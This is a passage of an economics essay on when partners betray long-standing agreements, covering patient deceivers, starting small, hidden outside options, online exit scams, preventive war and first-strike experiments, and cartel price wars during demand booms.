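A supplier's reputation resembles the resource in the last two rows. It does not wear out while the supplier behaves well, but a missing shipment destroys it at once. Waiting to deceive is most worthwhile under these conditions, especially if a few occasions matter far more than the rest. Suppose the stakes are usually 1 but have a 1 percent chance in each round of being much higher. With a δ of 0.9, a pure deceiver will wait for a high-stakes round if it is worth more than about 12.

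Axelrod and Iliev warn against judging one's own vulnerability by what happens when stakes are low or moderate. Axelrod's earlier paper suggested that leaders may be overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. A long quiet period may encourage that mistake, because leaders will have predicted many easy cases correctly.

In one of Axelrod and Iliev's cases, China supplied 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths in 2010. Manufacturers of cars and electronics need rare earths, and other countries had willingly closed their own mines and bought the cheaper Chinese product. That September, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler after a collision near disputed islands. Two weeks later, China stopped its rare-earth exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Japan, the United States and others then invested in production outside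 China, so the same threat would never work as well again. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China used a durable but conspicuous advantage too early, over a dispute that mattered less than others likely to come.

The case is good evidence that years of reliable supply do not show what a supplier will do in a political quarrel, but weaker evidence that governments follow the threshold rule. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China routinely used cyber espionage, even when the stakes were not especially high, because it expected its methods to stop working soon or to go unnoticed. They treat the export ban, which does not fit the rule, as a mistake. If such explanations are allowed, the model could fit almost any timing. It also does not include an opponent who adapts, which they leave to later research.

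### Starting small

A cautious party can learn about a partner before a crisis by starting with a small order and increasing the size after each success. *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson 1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson 2002) model partnerships in which each side is unsure of the other's intentions. In these models, cooperative partners do best by raising the stakes gradually. Some untrustworthy partners betray early, when betrayal does little damage, and the partners who remain have given some evidence of good faith.

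Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019) tested the idea in *Building Rational Cooperation on Their Own*. Their subjects played a prisoner's dilemma twice and could choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds. They learned to put less in the first round and more in the second, and they gained more from this division when they chose it themselves than when the experimenters imposed it. Many people are willing to cooperate if they think the other person will, and a first round with low stakes lets them identify each other. But two rounds give little opportunity to a patient deceiver, who may cooperate in the first round because the second is larger.

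Such a deceiver reveals himself early only if the stakes rise slowly. Suppose a partner can gain x by reneging in this round, gets nothing from honest trade and expects the stakes to grow by a factor g every round. Waiting one round to renege is worth δgx, so he reneges at once if g is less than 1/δ. To expose him, growth therefore has to stay below 11 percent per round if δ is 0.9, and below about 1 percent if δ is 0.99. The stakes take 25 rounds to grow tenfold at 10 percent per round and 232 rounds at 1 percent. If g is greater than 1/δ, he cooperates until the stakes stop rising and then reneges.

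Most untrustworthy partners also gain something from honest trade, which makes them harder to detect. If cooperation brings a partner 20 percent of what reneging would, then with a δ of 0.9 he prefers to wait even when the stakes do not grow. He gets 0.2 now and can renege next round for a gain worth 0.9 today, a total of 1.1 compared with 1 from reneging immediately. A slow start therefore screens out partners who are impatient or gain little from the relationship, but not patient ones who already profit from it.

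A party also cannot test its partner against temptations it does not control. The manufacturer chooses the size of its orders, but not what rival buyers offer in a shortage. Importers of Kenyan roses do seem to learn about their suppliers over time, but a buyer that has raised its orders from 100 parts to 1,000 still has not seen how its supplier would respond to a rival's offer of $160 apiece.

Axelrod mentions a different use of small steps. Countries that write a treaty can sometimes divide a troop withdrawal or an arms reduction into stages of roughly equal importance, so that breaking the treaty never suddenly becomes worth far more than before. This keeps each temptation too small to end cooperation, even if neither side learns anything about the other's motives.

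### A partner that hides a better offer

Models of starting small usually divide people into those who never want to cheat and those who always do. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (Halac, 2012) instead studies partners who differ only in what they could earn elsewhere, their outside option. A firm offers a worker a fixed wage and a legally unenforceable bonus for good results. The firm knows its own outside option, but the worker does not. Any firm would honor some bonus if the worker knew its outside option, but problems arise when firms hide it.

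Suppose two firms each earn 10 per period from employing their workers, and δ is 0.95. The committed firm could earn 2 elsewhere, so its future surplus is worth 152 and it would honor a bonus up to that amount. The other firm secretly plans to move abroad, where it could earn 8. Its future surplus is worth 38, and workers who knew of the plan would not believe a promise of more than that. But if workers think the firm is committed, it can promise 100, get the extra effort and leave without paying.

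The committed firm cannot prove its commitment by making a more generous offer, because the footloose firm does not intend to pay and would copy the offer. Halac shows that no choice of contract can fully separate the two. If the firm sets the terms, workers can learn which type it is only when a bonus falls due. They learn nothing from months in which poor results earn no bonus, even if the relationship is friendly.

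Workers who allow for this risk demand compensation. If 90 percent of firms are committed, a promise of 100 is worth 90 to the worker, and a committed firm has to promise 111 to motivate him as much as a certain 100 would. If 60 percent are committed, it would have to promise 167, which is more than even a committed firm would pay. Halac's own condition compares the benefit of stronger incentives with the cost of compensating the worker for the risk. Below a certain share of committed firms, both kinds offer only the small bonus that a footloose firm would honor. Neither kind reneges, so workers never find out which kind of firm they have.

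Above that share, the firms offer larger bonuses and the footloose one eventually reneges, though it may honor a few payments first. Suppose workers are 60 percent sure that their firm is committed, and a footloose firm would pay the next bonus half the time. If the firm pays, their confidence rises to 75 percent. They then respond more strongly to the next promise, so effort and bonuses can grow for some time. Eventually the promised bonus reaches a level at which a footloose firm is certain to default, so effort and promised bonuses may be at their highest just before the relationship ends.

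If the workers set the terms instead, a committed firm has the opposite reason to mislead them. It wants to seem ready to leave, because workers who know how much it needs them will demand more. To keep up that impression it may reject their offers, so a firm that threatens to leave may be the one that would lose most by leaving.

Halac mentions some well-known broken promises. The investment banks First Boston and Goldman Sachs unexpectedly cut their discretionary year-end bonuses, and in the 1990s IBM abandoned an implicit promise not to lay workers off. These cases show that firms with valuable reputations sometimes renege, but not that the firms had hidden their outside options, since a bad year could also have led them to renege. When Eastman Kodak's employees began to worry about restructuring and a possible takeover, the company instead introduced a formal plan that guaranteed severance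 pay and other benefits, so they no longer had to guess how committed it was.

### Ratings and exit scams

Buyers in online marketplaces rely on sellers' records to decide which strangers to trust. eBay's summary score counted a seller's positive, neutral and negative ratings but did not show the prices of the items buyers complained about. Under such a system, a seller can earn 200 good ratings on $5 cables and then advertise ten laptops at $900 each. Even if he loses $1 on every cable, the record costs him $200, and he can take in $9,000 before the first buyer complains.

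Some sellers have bought good ratings for pennies. *Reputation in Online Auctions* (Brown and Morgan, 2006) describes eBay listings for nearly worthless items that people traded to collect positive feedback. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortaçsu, 2010) follows the histories of eBay sellers and finds that they received more negative feedback just before they left the site than over their careers as a whole. This would happen if some sellers used their good reputations to cheat buyers before leaving. It would also happen if sellers whose businesses were failing shipped late and didn't answer messages, so the pattern doesn't by itself show that sellers planned to cheat.

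In an exit scam, a trader or a whole marketplace takes customers' money and disappears. Darknet markets, which sell mostly illegal goods through hidden websites, are especially vulnerable because their customers cannot go to the police. Many of these markets use escrow, holding the buyer's payment until the goods arrive. This protects buyers from dishonest sellers but gives the market's operator a large temptation to steal the money. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, then one of the largest darknet markets, vanished with millions of dollars' worth of bitcoin they were holding for customers.

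Suppose a market has sales of $1 million a month, keeps 4 percent as commission and holds two weeks of sales, or $500,000, in escrow. With a monthly δ of 0.95, the operator's future commissions are worth $760,000, so it does better to stay honest. If police raids on rival sites lower its chance of surviving each month and δ falls to 0.9, the same commissions are worth only $360,000, and the operator does better to take the escrow and close. Its customers may have seen thousands of trades go through without trouble. The operator could have taken the whole balance during any of those trades, but it was better off waiting because its future business was worth more. The customers' ratings did not measure that value, so they would not show that it had fallen.

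Some markets have reduced the temptation by using bitcoin payments that need approval from two of three parties: the buyer, the seller and the operator. The operator can still settle a dispute by siding with one of the traders, but it cannot take the money alone.

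## When breaking the agreement removes the punisher

The operators of Evolution escaped punishment by disappearing. A party can also escape it by destroying the victim or leaving it too weak to respond. A state may disarm its neighbour in a surprise attack, and a ruler may arrest the allies who could have deposed him. The self-enforcement constraint does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the victim can still punish the breach.

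Take two armed clans that share the revenue of a port. Each earns 10 per period after paying its guards. If one attacks, the fighting disrupts business and the attacker earns only 5 in that period. A successful attacker then holds the port alone, needs fewer guards and earns 30 in every later period. An attacker that fails earns nothing from then on. Let q be the chance of success. Keeping the peace is worth 10/(1 − δ) and attacking is worth 5 + 30qδ/(1 − δ), so attack pays if

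q > (1 + δ)/(6δ).

The table compares this threshold with the breaking point of an ordinary agreement.

| Discount factor | Largest ordinary temptation a clan resists | Attack pays if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 37.5% |
| 0.95 | 190 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 990 | 33.5% |

A more patient clan resists larger ordinary temptations but will attack with a lower chance of winning. An ordinary breach brings a gain now and a loss later, whereas an attack costs 5 now and may bring in an extra 20 in every later period, so attack appeals more to a clan that gives more weight to later income. Patience has this effect only if the chance of winning is above one in three. Below that, the attacker's average later income is less than 10, and attack is not worthwhile at any discount factor.

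The result depends on the loser being unable to punish the winner. If a defeated clan could still raid the port and hold the winner's income down to 10, neither clan would gain by attacking, however patient it was.

### The cost of an armed peace

Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, found a similar effect in a model of conflict over time. The parties waste more when they value the future more, when their resources are larger or can grow faster, and when conflict is more effective. Their model does not let the parties settle, so it explains wasteful arming better than it explains the choice between war and peace.

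*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models two sides that compete for a prize in every period, where either can eliminate the other by fighting. They can agree on how to divide the current prize, but they cannot make a binding promise to disarm, so both keep paying for weapons. If they fight, they destroy part of the current prize. The winner then takes the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs weapons, because the loser is gone.

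In their numerical version, the prize is worth 100, each side spends 30 per period on arms, and a fight destroys 30. A war ends the arms spending, so it saves the two sides a combined 60 in every later period. War leaves them with more in total if those savings, worth 60δ/(1 − δ), exceed the 30 destroyed, which is true for any δ above one third. The factor δ/(1 − δ), which raises the breaking point of an ordinary agreement, here multiplies the savings from getting rid of a rival. Neither side can bribe the other to keep the peace, because an armed peace leaves less to share than a war does.

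Both sides would do even better if they disarmed and divided the prize. In an ordinary repeated game, each could sustain that agreement by threatening to rearm if the other broke it. Here, a side that has disarmed and been attacked may not survive to carry out the threat.

When McBride and Skaperdas let each side choose how much to arm, greater patience also led both sides to spend more on weapons. If a fight destroys half the current prize, raising the discount factor δ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles each side's spending.

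They tested the version with fixed arms on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The computer paired the students, who chose "split" or "flip" once in each match. If both chose split, each earned 20 points in every round. If either chose flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner earned 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points and then earned nothing. The chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75.

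The students chose flip 27 percent of the time when there was no second round, 63 percent when the chance of another round was 0.5, and 66 percent when it was 0.75. Since one flip was enough to start a conflict, the share of pairs that settled fell from 51 percent to 13 percent and then 8 percent. The small rise from 63 to 66 percent could easily be chance, and the theory predicts conflict in both cases.

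These results show that people can see when a longer future makes conflict more profitable. They are weaker evidence about betrayal, because a player who chose conflict also raised the partner's expected earnings. With a 0.75 chance of another round, conflict gave each player an average of 155 points, while settlement gave only 80. The students also made only one choice per match and had no chance to disarm or build trust.

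### A partner that is growing stronger

In a preventive war, a state attacks because it expects to be weaker relative to its rival later. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, modelled this as a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but one cannot credibly promise to keep it.

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley used Fearon's model to study the effect of patience. Two states divide a resource worth 1 in each period. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts or fights. If they fight, each side loses 0.2, and the winner keeps the whole resource for good. The declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war in the first period and a 30 percent chance after that.

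With a δ of 0.7, fighting now is worth 2.13 to the declining state. If it keeps the peace, the most it can receive this period is the whole resource, worth 1. From the next period on, the rising state will offer just enough to deter an attack, and those offers are worth 0.56 today. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.56, which is less than 2.13, so the declining state attacks.

Both states would prefer a permanent deal that gave the declining one two thirds of the resource to a war. The deal is worth 2.22 to the declining state and 1.11 to the rising one, compared with 2.13 and 0.8 from war. But once the rising state has grown strong, it could get 2.13 by fighting, so it would no longer accept one third. The declining state could punish it for breaking the deal only by going to war, which the declining state would probably lose by then.

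Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, and c the declining state's cost of war. Fearon's condition for preventive war is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

A higher δ raises the left side and lowers the right, so patience makes war more likely. If δ is 0.3 and the odds are the same, the condition fails, and a first-period offer of 0.73 is enough to prevent war.

Tingley had 36 students play this game with a continuation probability of 0.3 (the short horizon) and another 36 play it with a probability of 0.7 (the long horizon). In a first full set of matches against different opponents, the two groups rejected similar shares of first-period offers, 55 percent under the short horizon and 54 percent under the long one. In a second set, they rejected 51 percent under the short horizon and 63 percent under the long one, a difference that could still be chance (p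 = 0.08, one-sided). Among offers of at least 0.7, the gap was clearer, at 35 percent against 61 percent.

The effect was in the direction the theory predicts but smaller, since the theory predicts that no offers will be rejected under the short horizon and all will be rejected under the long one. Many short-horizon rejections were probably responses to poor offers, which averaged 0.63 in the second set, below the model's 0.73. Subjects also needed practice before the horizon affected their choices, and a government facing a rising rival may have had none.

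Wars can also start because each side overestimates its own strength. McBride and Skaperdas cite Powell (2006) for the view that such mistakes cannot explain the start of the Second World War. They also doubt that mistakes explain why civil wars have lasted more than seven years on average, since by then each side should know roughly how strong the other is.

A similar problem arises within governments. In *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes*, Svolik (2009) models a dictator who shares power with allies. No court can enforce the bargain, so the allies can hold him to it only by threatening to overthrow him. The dictator tries to gain power at their expense, and they cannot clearly see what he is doing. Because rebellion is risky, they may not rebel when they only suspect a power grab. If enough of these grabs succeed, the dictator becomes too strong to depose and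 the allies must accept whatever he gives them.

With the payoffs from the port and a δ of 0.95, allies whose coup would succeed one time in three can demand about 10 per period, because they would do better by rebelling if they got less. If the dictator reduces their chance of success to one in five, they can demand only about 6, and at one in ten only about 3. Allies who foresee this may do better to rebel over an early, minor seizure of power, even if outsiders think they are overreacting.

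### Striking out of fear

A party may attack even if it would rather have peace. In the port example, a clan with a δ of 0.95 that feels safe attacks only if its chance of success is above 34 percent. Suppose the clan comes to believe that in each period there is a 5 percent chance that its rival will wipe it out. Peace is then worth about 103 to it instead of 200, and it will attack if its chance of success is above 17 percent. A rival that knows this has more reason to attack first.

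Abbink and de Haan (2014), in *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, tested whether fear alone can start a conflict. Two players built up earnings over many rounds, and in any round either could "deactivate" the other. The victim lost all its earnings, earned much less afterwards and could no longer strike back, while the attacker gained no money. Using four treatments designed to separate spite, fear of spite and trust, they found a strong fear of spite but no pure spite. Mutual trust considerably reduced hostility. A later paper by Abbink and others reports that as many as 80 percent of subjects struck.

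*Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, a 2017 study of 176 participants in a related game, reached a similar conclusion. It found that fear, not spite, led people to attack members of another group.

In these games, a player who cared only about money and expected the same of the other player would never strike. A nervous player may still fear a strike that makes no financial sense, so a partner's clean record cannot fully reassure them. The experiments do not show how often people would attack a partner for profit.

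### Retaliation that survives a first strike

The best-known remedy is to make sure the victim can still retaliate. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union put nuclear missiles on submarines, which an attacker could not reliably find and destroy. Strategists called the resulting standoff mutually assured destruction.

In the port example, suppose an attack would succeed 60 percent of the time against a clan with no reserve. If the victim also has a hidden force with a 50 percent chance of surviving and retaking the port, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to 30 percent, and attacking is not worthwhile at any level of patience. But if better scouting lowers that 50 percent chance to 40 percent, the attacker succeeds 36 percent of the time, which is enough to tempt a clan with a δ of 0.95.

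In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) added weapons to the first-strike game. In each of 12 rounds, players earned between AU$1.70 and AU$3.40 from a lottery and could buy one rocket for AU$1. A strike cost AU$1.50 and succeeded only if the attacker had more rockets. If the two players had the same number, it destroyed both. A player who was struck lost all past lottery earnings and received only 10 percent of later ones. A final round allowed strikes but no purchases.

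| Treatment | Pairs in which someone struck |
|---|---|
| Both players see each other's rockets | 13 of 29 (45%) |
| Neither sees the other's rockets | 3 of 29 (10%) |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| One starts half a rocket ahead, and the two can trade | 7 of 26 (27%) |

When both players could see the rockets, peace depended heavily on keeping the numbers equal. In 12 pairs both players bought a rocket in every round, and none of these pairs fought. In the other 17 pairs one player fell behind at some point, and 13 of these pairs ended in a strike, usually as soon as that happened. Staying equally armed was expensive, since each player spent AU$12 on rockets that served only as a deterrent, in an experiment where subjects earned AU$31.50 on average.

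Hiding the rockets prevented most strikes. In 16 of the pairs with hidden rockets, one player was ahead at some point, but neither player knew it, so neither could be sure that a strike was safe. Secrecy about strength may help deter an attack. But an attack can also be provoked by secrecy about intentions, and the essay *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* mentions a related paradox raised by the physicist Leo Szilard. A country might want to give foreign spies immunity, because only they could convince its enemy that it was not preparing a surprise attack.

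Peace can also last when one player has a large advantage. When one player started ahead, nine pairs avoided a strike, and in seven of them one player kept a lead of at least one and a half rockets. Since players could buy only one rocket per round, the leader could wait to see whether the other was catching up. In 15 of the 21 pairs that fought, the gap was only half a rocket. The sample of peaceful pairs is small, and the weaker player in them was safe only because the stronger one chose not to strike.

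Real deterrence reduces the temptation to attack, but it is also expensive and can turn a technical fault into a war. Abbink and colleagues note that the United States spent 9.1 percent of its national income on defence in 1967. They also describe a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet early-warning system showed five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that the system was wrong and did not pass the warning on.

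### Third parties and gradual shifts

If the victim cannot punish an attacker, outsiders may. Suppose they would take half of a successful attacker's later income from the port, leaving it with 15 per period. With a δ of 0.95, attacking would then be worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeded 68 percent, up from 34 percent.

The outsiders must be strong enough to defeat the winner after it has taken the victim's resources. They also need a reason to act, since a victim that has lost everything cannot repay them and the winner can offer them a share of the port. Their promise to punish therefore has to be self-enforcing too.

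McBride and Skaperdas point to independent courts, checks and balances and other institutions that could enforce long-term agreements. These are expensive and slow to build. Valuing the future more can make war more likely where such institutions are missing, but it also gives people more reason to invest in creating them.

Preventive war can also be avoided if power shifts gradually. In Fearon's model with a δ of 0.7, a sudden rise in one state's chance of winning from 30 to 70 percent causes war. If its chance rises to 45 percent, then 65 and then 70, the declining state no longer gains by attacking. The rising state has more periods in which to compensate its rival, and it hands over almost the whole resource in the first two. The more patient the states are, the slower the shift has to be. With a δ of 0.95, the same rise has to take at least 17 periods.

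A large payment at the start could also keep the peace. In the sudden version, the declining state would need 1.57 in the first period to stay at peace, but the resource is worth only 1. If the rising state could borrow the difference, it could pay enough to prevent war. McBride and Skaperdas stress that borrowing would not help in their model, because the cost of weapons makes peace too expensive.

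In *Preventive wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2023) ran a two-stage bargaining experiment in which one side, the rising side, was more likely to win a war in the second stage than in the first. There were fewer wars when this shift was smaller, when the rising side could commit to its later offer, when the players could communicate, and when they interacted repeatedly. The effect of repeated interaction seems to contradict Tingley's result, but the two experiments tested different things. Tingley lengthened a game in which the loser of a war received nothing for the rest of the match. If the same players can meet again in a new game, the loser has another chance to punish.

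States often cannot slow a shift in power. A state's economy may grow faster than its neighbour's for decades, and a new weapon may change the balance in a year. Tingley cites work by Chadefaux (2009) showing that the commitment problem can disappear if the parties bargain over power itself. But a rising state that agrees to limit its arms may rearm in secret, and the other side may then be too weak to enforce the limit.

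### The price of destroying a partner

Wars cost far more than a few units of lost revenue, but these models can still apply if the attacker values future income enough. Suppose the attacking clan in the port loses 40 during the attack instead of earning 5. With a δ of 0.5, it will never attack, even if it is certain to win. With a δ of 0.95, it attacks if its chance of success is above 42 percent, because it weighs the one-time loss against many years of higher income.

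Lasting damage deters patient attackers much better. If the attack ruined half the port for good, the required chance of success would rise to 68 percent. A long war also deters attackers, because it delays the prize. If periods are months and the fighting lasts seven years, a clan with a δ of 0.95 will not attack however likely it is to win, and one with a δ of 0.99 needs a 55 percent chance of winning. The delay will not deter an attacker that expects a quick victory.

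A victim may be able to make conquest less profitable even after losing. *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden, 2014) found that when players met only once, letting the loser destroy its own resources could reduce fighting. When the same players met repeatedly, some groups stopped fighting, often after a violent start. To reach peace, players first had to make themselves vulnerable and pass up the chance to take a defeated opponent's resources. But defeated players in this game were still there in the next round, and a player who could be eliminated would take a much greater risk by making itself vulnerable.

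An attacker that destroys its partner also loses whatever the partner would have produced. Suppose trade between the two clans raises each one's income in peace from 10 to 20, and a successful attacker still earns 30. With a δ of 0.95, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 69 percent. But an attacker that subjugates its partner instead of destroying it may keep some of the trade. If the winner then earns 35, the threshold falls to 59 percent.

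When players in the 2019 experiment could trade, they bargained over AU$7 in each round, and the share of pairs in which someone struck fell from 70 percent to 27 percent. Most of the peaceful pairs divided the money equally. A strike brought the attacker no profit even without trade, so the drop shows that people are less willing to act on their fears when doing so costs them more. It does not show that trade would restrain someone who expected to profit from conquest.

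The historical evidence is also mixed. Abbink and colleagues note that the European powers traded heavily before the First World War, while the Cold War blocs traded little and never fought each other directly. Trade may even hasten a preventive war if it helps one partner grow faster. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, propose an experiment to test this, in which closer economic ties give the two sides more to share but also speed up the shift in power. A declining state would then have more to lose from going to war now, but also less time left to win one.

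## Cartels and price wars when demand rises

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high, limit output or stay out of one another's markets. Competition laws in the United States, the European Union and many other places now forbid such agreements, so no member can sue another for undercutting the agreed price. If one firm cheats on a price-fixing agreement, the others survive and can cut their own prices the next month, so the ordinary self-enforcement constraint applies again.

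Cartels are also useful to study because the temptation to cheat changes with demand. A member that undercuts the others takes their customers, and in a boom there are more customers to take. Researchers can often measure demand from harvests, national income or the weather, without relying on the conspirators, and then compare it with prices.

### Why a cartel may cut prices in a boom

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) presents the standard model, which the two had set out at greater length in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984). Several firms sell identical goods. Each period, they all see how strong demand is before setting their prices, and the firm with the lowest price can take the whole market. If any firm undercuts the agreed price, all of them compete from the next period on, which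 drives their profits to zero. Because demand in one period does not depend on demand in the last, a boom raises what a firm can gain by cheating today but not what it expects to earn from cooperating later.

Suppose two firms share a monopoly profit of 100 in slack periods and 200 in booms, and the two are equally likely. If they always charge the monopoly price, each earns 50 in slack periods and 100 in booms, an average of 75. In a boom, a firm that cuts its price slightly takes nearly the whole 200 instead of its half, so the temptation is 100. It then loses an average of 75 in every later period, worth 75δ/(1 − δ) today. This loss is large enough to deter the price cut if δ is at least 4/7, or about 0.57.

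At a δ of 0.55, the future profits are worth only about 92, and either firm would cheat in a boom. The cartel can prevent this by charging less in booms, so that there is less profit to steal. Reducing the boom profit to 183 would bring the temptation down to 92, but it would also make future cooperation less valuable, so the cartel has to reduce it further. If B is the total boom profit, the temptation is B/2 and each firm's average future profit is 25 + B/4. The constraint is then

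B/2 ≤ (0.55/0.45)(25 + B/4),

which gives a B of at most about 157. The cartel survives by giving up 43 of its profit in every boom. If δ is 0.5, it can take no more in a boom than in a slack period, and below 0.5 it cannot hold any price above cost.

The price may have to fall a long way. Suppose the goods cost nothing to make, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and a boom doubles the number of buyers at every price. The monopoly price is then the same in both kinds of period, say $10. To keep its boom profit down to 157, the cartel has to charge about $5.40. The model therefore predicts lower markups in booms while every member keeps to the agreement, though an outsider who saw the price fall by almost half in the busiest months might conclude that the cartel had collapsed.

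Rotemberg and Saloner also consider a cartel that can choose only between the monopoly price and full competition, perhaps because its members cannot coordinate on anything more complicated. Such a cartel does have price wars in booms. Suppose booms come in one period out of ten and δ is 0.6. The temptation in a boom is 100, but even uninterrupted future cooperation would be worth only about 83, so both firms expect a price war and cut their prices. In slack periods the temptation is 50 and future cooperation is worth about 68, so they go back to colluding after the boom. A cartel that could adjust its price would earn about 159 in each boom.

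The temptation also grows with the number of firms, because each has a smaller profit to protect and more of its rivals' sales to take. In the original example, seven firms need a δ of about 0.89 to charge the monopoly price in booms. A period here is the time the others take to notice a price cut and respond. If firms value a dollar next year at 80 cents today, two firms can keep the monopoly price as long as they respond to price cuts within two and a half years, but seven must respond within about six months. Booms should therefore mainly threaten cartels that have many members or are slow to detect cheating.

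The prediction also requires that a cheater can serve the customers it wins. Rotemberg and Saloner show that if costs rise with output, a cheater may not want to supply the whole market, and the cartel's price can start to rise again in the strongest booms. If firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge, higher demand does not always increase the temptation to cheat. *Cartel Stability under Capacity Constraints*, which also models whether firms want to join the cartel, predicts the opposite, that large cartels fail when demand is low and their members have a lot of idle capacity.

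### Price wars that nobody's cheating caused

Firms in Rotemberg and Saloner's model see every price their rivals charge. Green and Porter (1984) studied firms that cannot monitor one another as well. *Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2002) describes each firm in their model as seeing the market price but not its rivals' output. When the price drops, a firm cannot tell whether demand has fallen or a rival has secretly produced more. The firms have to respond with a price war in either case, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished.

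In a simplified version, two firms share a monopoly profit of 100 a month, and neither can see the other's price. Each month there is a 10 percent chance that no customers come. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether no customers came or its rival took them all. The firms have agreed that after any month in which one of them sells nothing, they will compete for two months and then resume cooperation.

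With a δ of 0.9, neither firm cheats, because cheating brings in an extra 50 but makes a price war certain, which costs the cheater about 66 in later profits. A one-month war would cost only 37, too little to deter cheating. The firms still have to start a price war whenever customers fail to appear, even though both can work out that neither had any reason to cheat. They spend about one month in six in price wars.

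In Green and Porter's model, price wars follow apparent falls in demand, while Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel lowers prices when demand is visibly high. Both predictions can hold for the same cartel. It may see a boom coming and agree on lower prices, then mistake an unexpected slump for cheating.

Athey and colleagues give another reason why a low price may not be a breach. In their model, firms see one another's prices but not costs. Patient firms often do best by all charging the same fixed price, whatever their costs. Less patient firms may let a member whose costs have dropped charge less without retaliation, because that member would otherwise be too tempted to cheat. When demand also varies, these permitted cuts may occur only in periods of high demand. A researcher who sees one member cut its price in a boom therefore cannot tell from the price alone whether that firm has broken the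 agreement.

### When firms can see what is coming

Rotemberg and Saloner's result depends on booms being no more likely after a boom than after a slack period. They note that firms might keep colluding in a boom if they knew that future demand would be high too. In the example with a δ of 0.55, if each period has an 80 percent chance of being followed by one of the same kind, future cooperation is worth 104 to each firm in a boom instead of 92. That exceeds the temptation of 100, so the cartel can charge the monopoly price in every period.

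Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, credit Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) with reversing Rotemberg and Saloner's pattern by linking demand in one period to demand in the next. Suppose the monopoly profit follows a cycle that both firms know, and each firm has a δ of 0.53. The table shows the most profit the two firms can take without either wanting to cheat.

| Phase of the cycle | Monopoly profit | Most the cartel can take |
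|---|---|---|
| Trough | 100 | 100 |
| Rising | 150 | 150 |
| Peak | 200 | 147 |
| Falling | 150 | 139 |

Demand is at the same level in the rising and falling phases, but when it is rising the firms can take the full monopoly profit because the peak comes next. When it is falling, the trough comes next, so they have less future profit to lose and must lower their price. The largest cut still comes at the peak, because demand is at its highest and about to fall.

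Bagwell and Staiger (1997) distinguish temporary jumps in demand from changes in its rate of growth. A temporary jump raises only the temptation to cheat. Faster growth that is likely to last also raises the value of future cooperation, so it may not necessarily make the agreement harder to keep. High sales alone therefore do not show that a cartel is close to collapse.

Borenstein and Shepard (1996) looked for this forward-looking behaviour in American petrol retailing. They found that, at a given level of current demand, margins were higher when demand was likely to rise the following month. That fits the theory of collusion better than the idea that stations simply charge more when they are busy. But margins also widen when wholesale prices fall faster than stations cut their own, so margins alone do not show that the stations were colluding.

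### Cement, cars and grain trains

Economists had traditionally expected price wars in recessions, when firms with high fixed costs are desperate for sales. Rotemberg and Saloner tested this in several industries, including cement, which the economist F. M. Scherer had cited as a case of repeated price-cutting in bad times. Between 1947 and 1981, when gross national product grew one percentage point faster, the price of cement relative to other prices tended to grow about 0.4 to 0.9 points more slowly. The relative price rose in the recession years of 1954 and 1958, and fell in the boom of 1955 and again in 1959.

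These figures count against the idea that cement makers fought price wars mainly in recessions. They are weaker evidence that booms tempted the firms to cheat, because the regressions had no direct measure of demand for cement or of the industry's capacity. The relative price of cement would also fall in a boom if cement makers were slow to change their prices while other prices rose.

For cars, Rotemberg and Saloner relied on Bresnahan (1981), who compared competitive and collusive models of pricing. The collusive model fitted 1954, when GNP fell by 1 percent, and 1956, when it grew by 2 percent. The competitive model fitted 1955, when GNP grew by 7 percent and car production rose by 45 percent. A price war would itself raise car sales, so the jump in production does not show whether the rise in demand or the price war came first. GNP growth is better evidence that demand rose first, but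 this is only one price war.

Rotemberg and Saloner also compared 20 manufacturing industries. For each, they measured the correlation between employment and the ratio of wages to the price of the industry's output. If firms cut their prices when business is good, wages rise relative to those prices as employment rises. The correlation was positive in seven of the ten more concentrated industries, in which a few firms made most of the sales, and in three of the ten less concentrated ones. A difference that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. They divided the industries at the median level of concentration, a cutoff they call somewhat arbitrary. It put printing among the less concentrated industries, even though many newspapers have few local competitors.

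The most closely studied case is the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of American railroads that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s. Its members competed with ships on the Great Lakes, which could not sail while ice blocked the Straits of Mackinac, so a long freeze raised demand for rail transport. In *A Study of Cartel Stability*, Porter (1983) used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads had switched between collusion and competition. The table combines his yearly index of how far they departed from the agreement with two measures of demand that Rotemberg and Saloner collected. The count of days the straits were closed excludes January to March, when they were always closed.

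| Year | Departure from the agreement | Days closed, April to December | National grain harvest (1880 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 0.00 | 35 | 100 |
| 1881 | 0.44 | 69 | 76 |
| 1882 | 0.21 | 35 | 100 |
| 1883 | 0.00 | 58 | 97 |
| 1884 | 0.40 | 58 | 110 |
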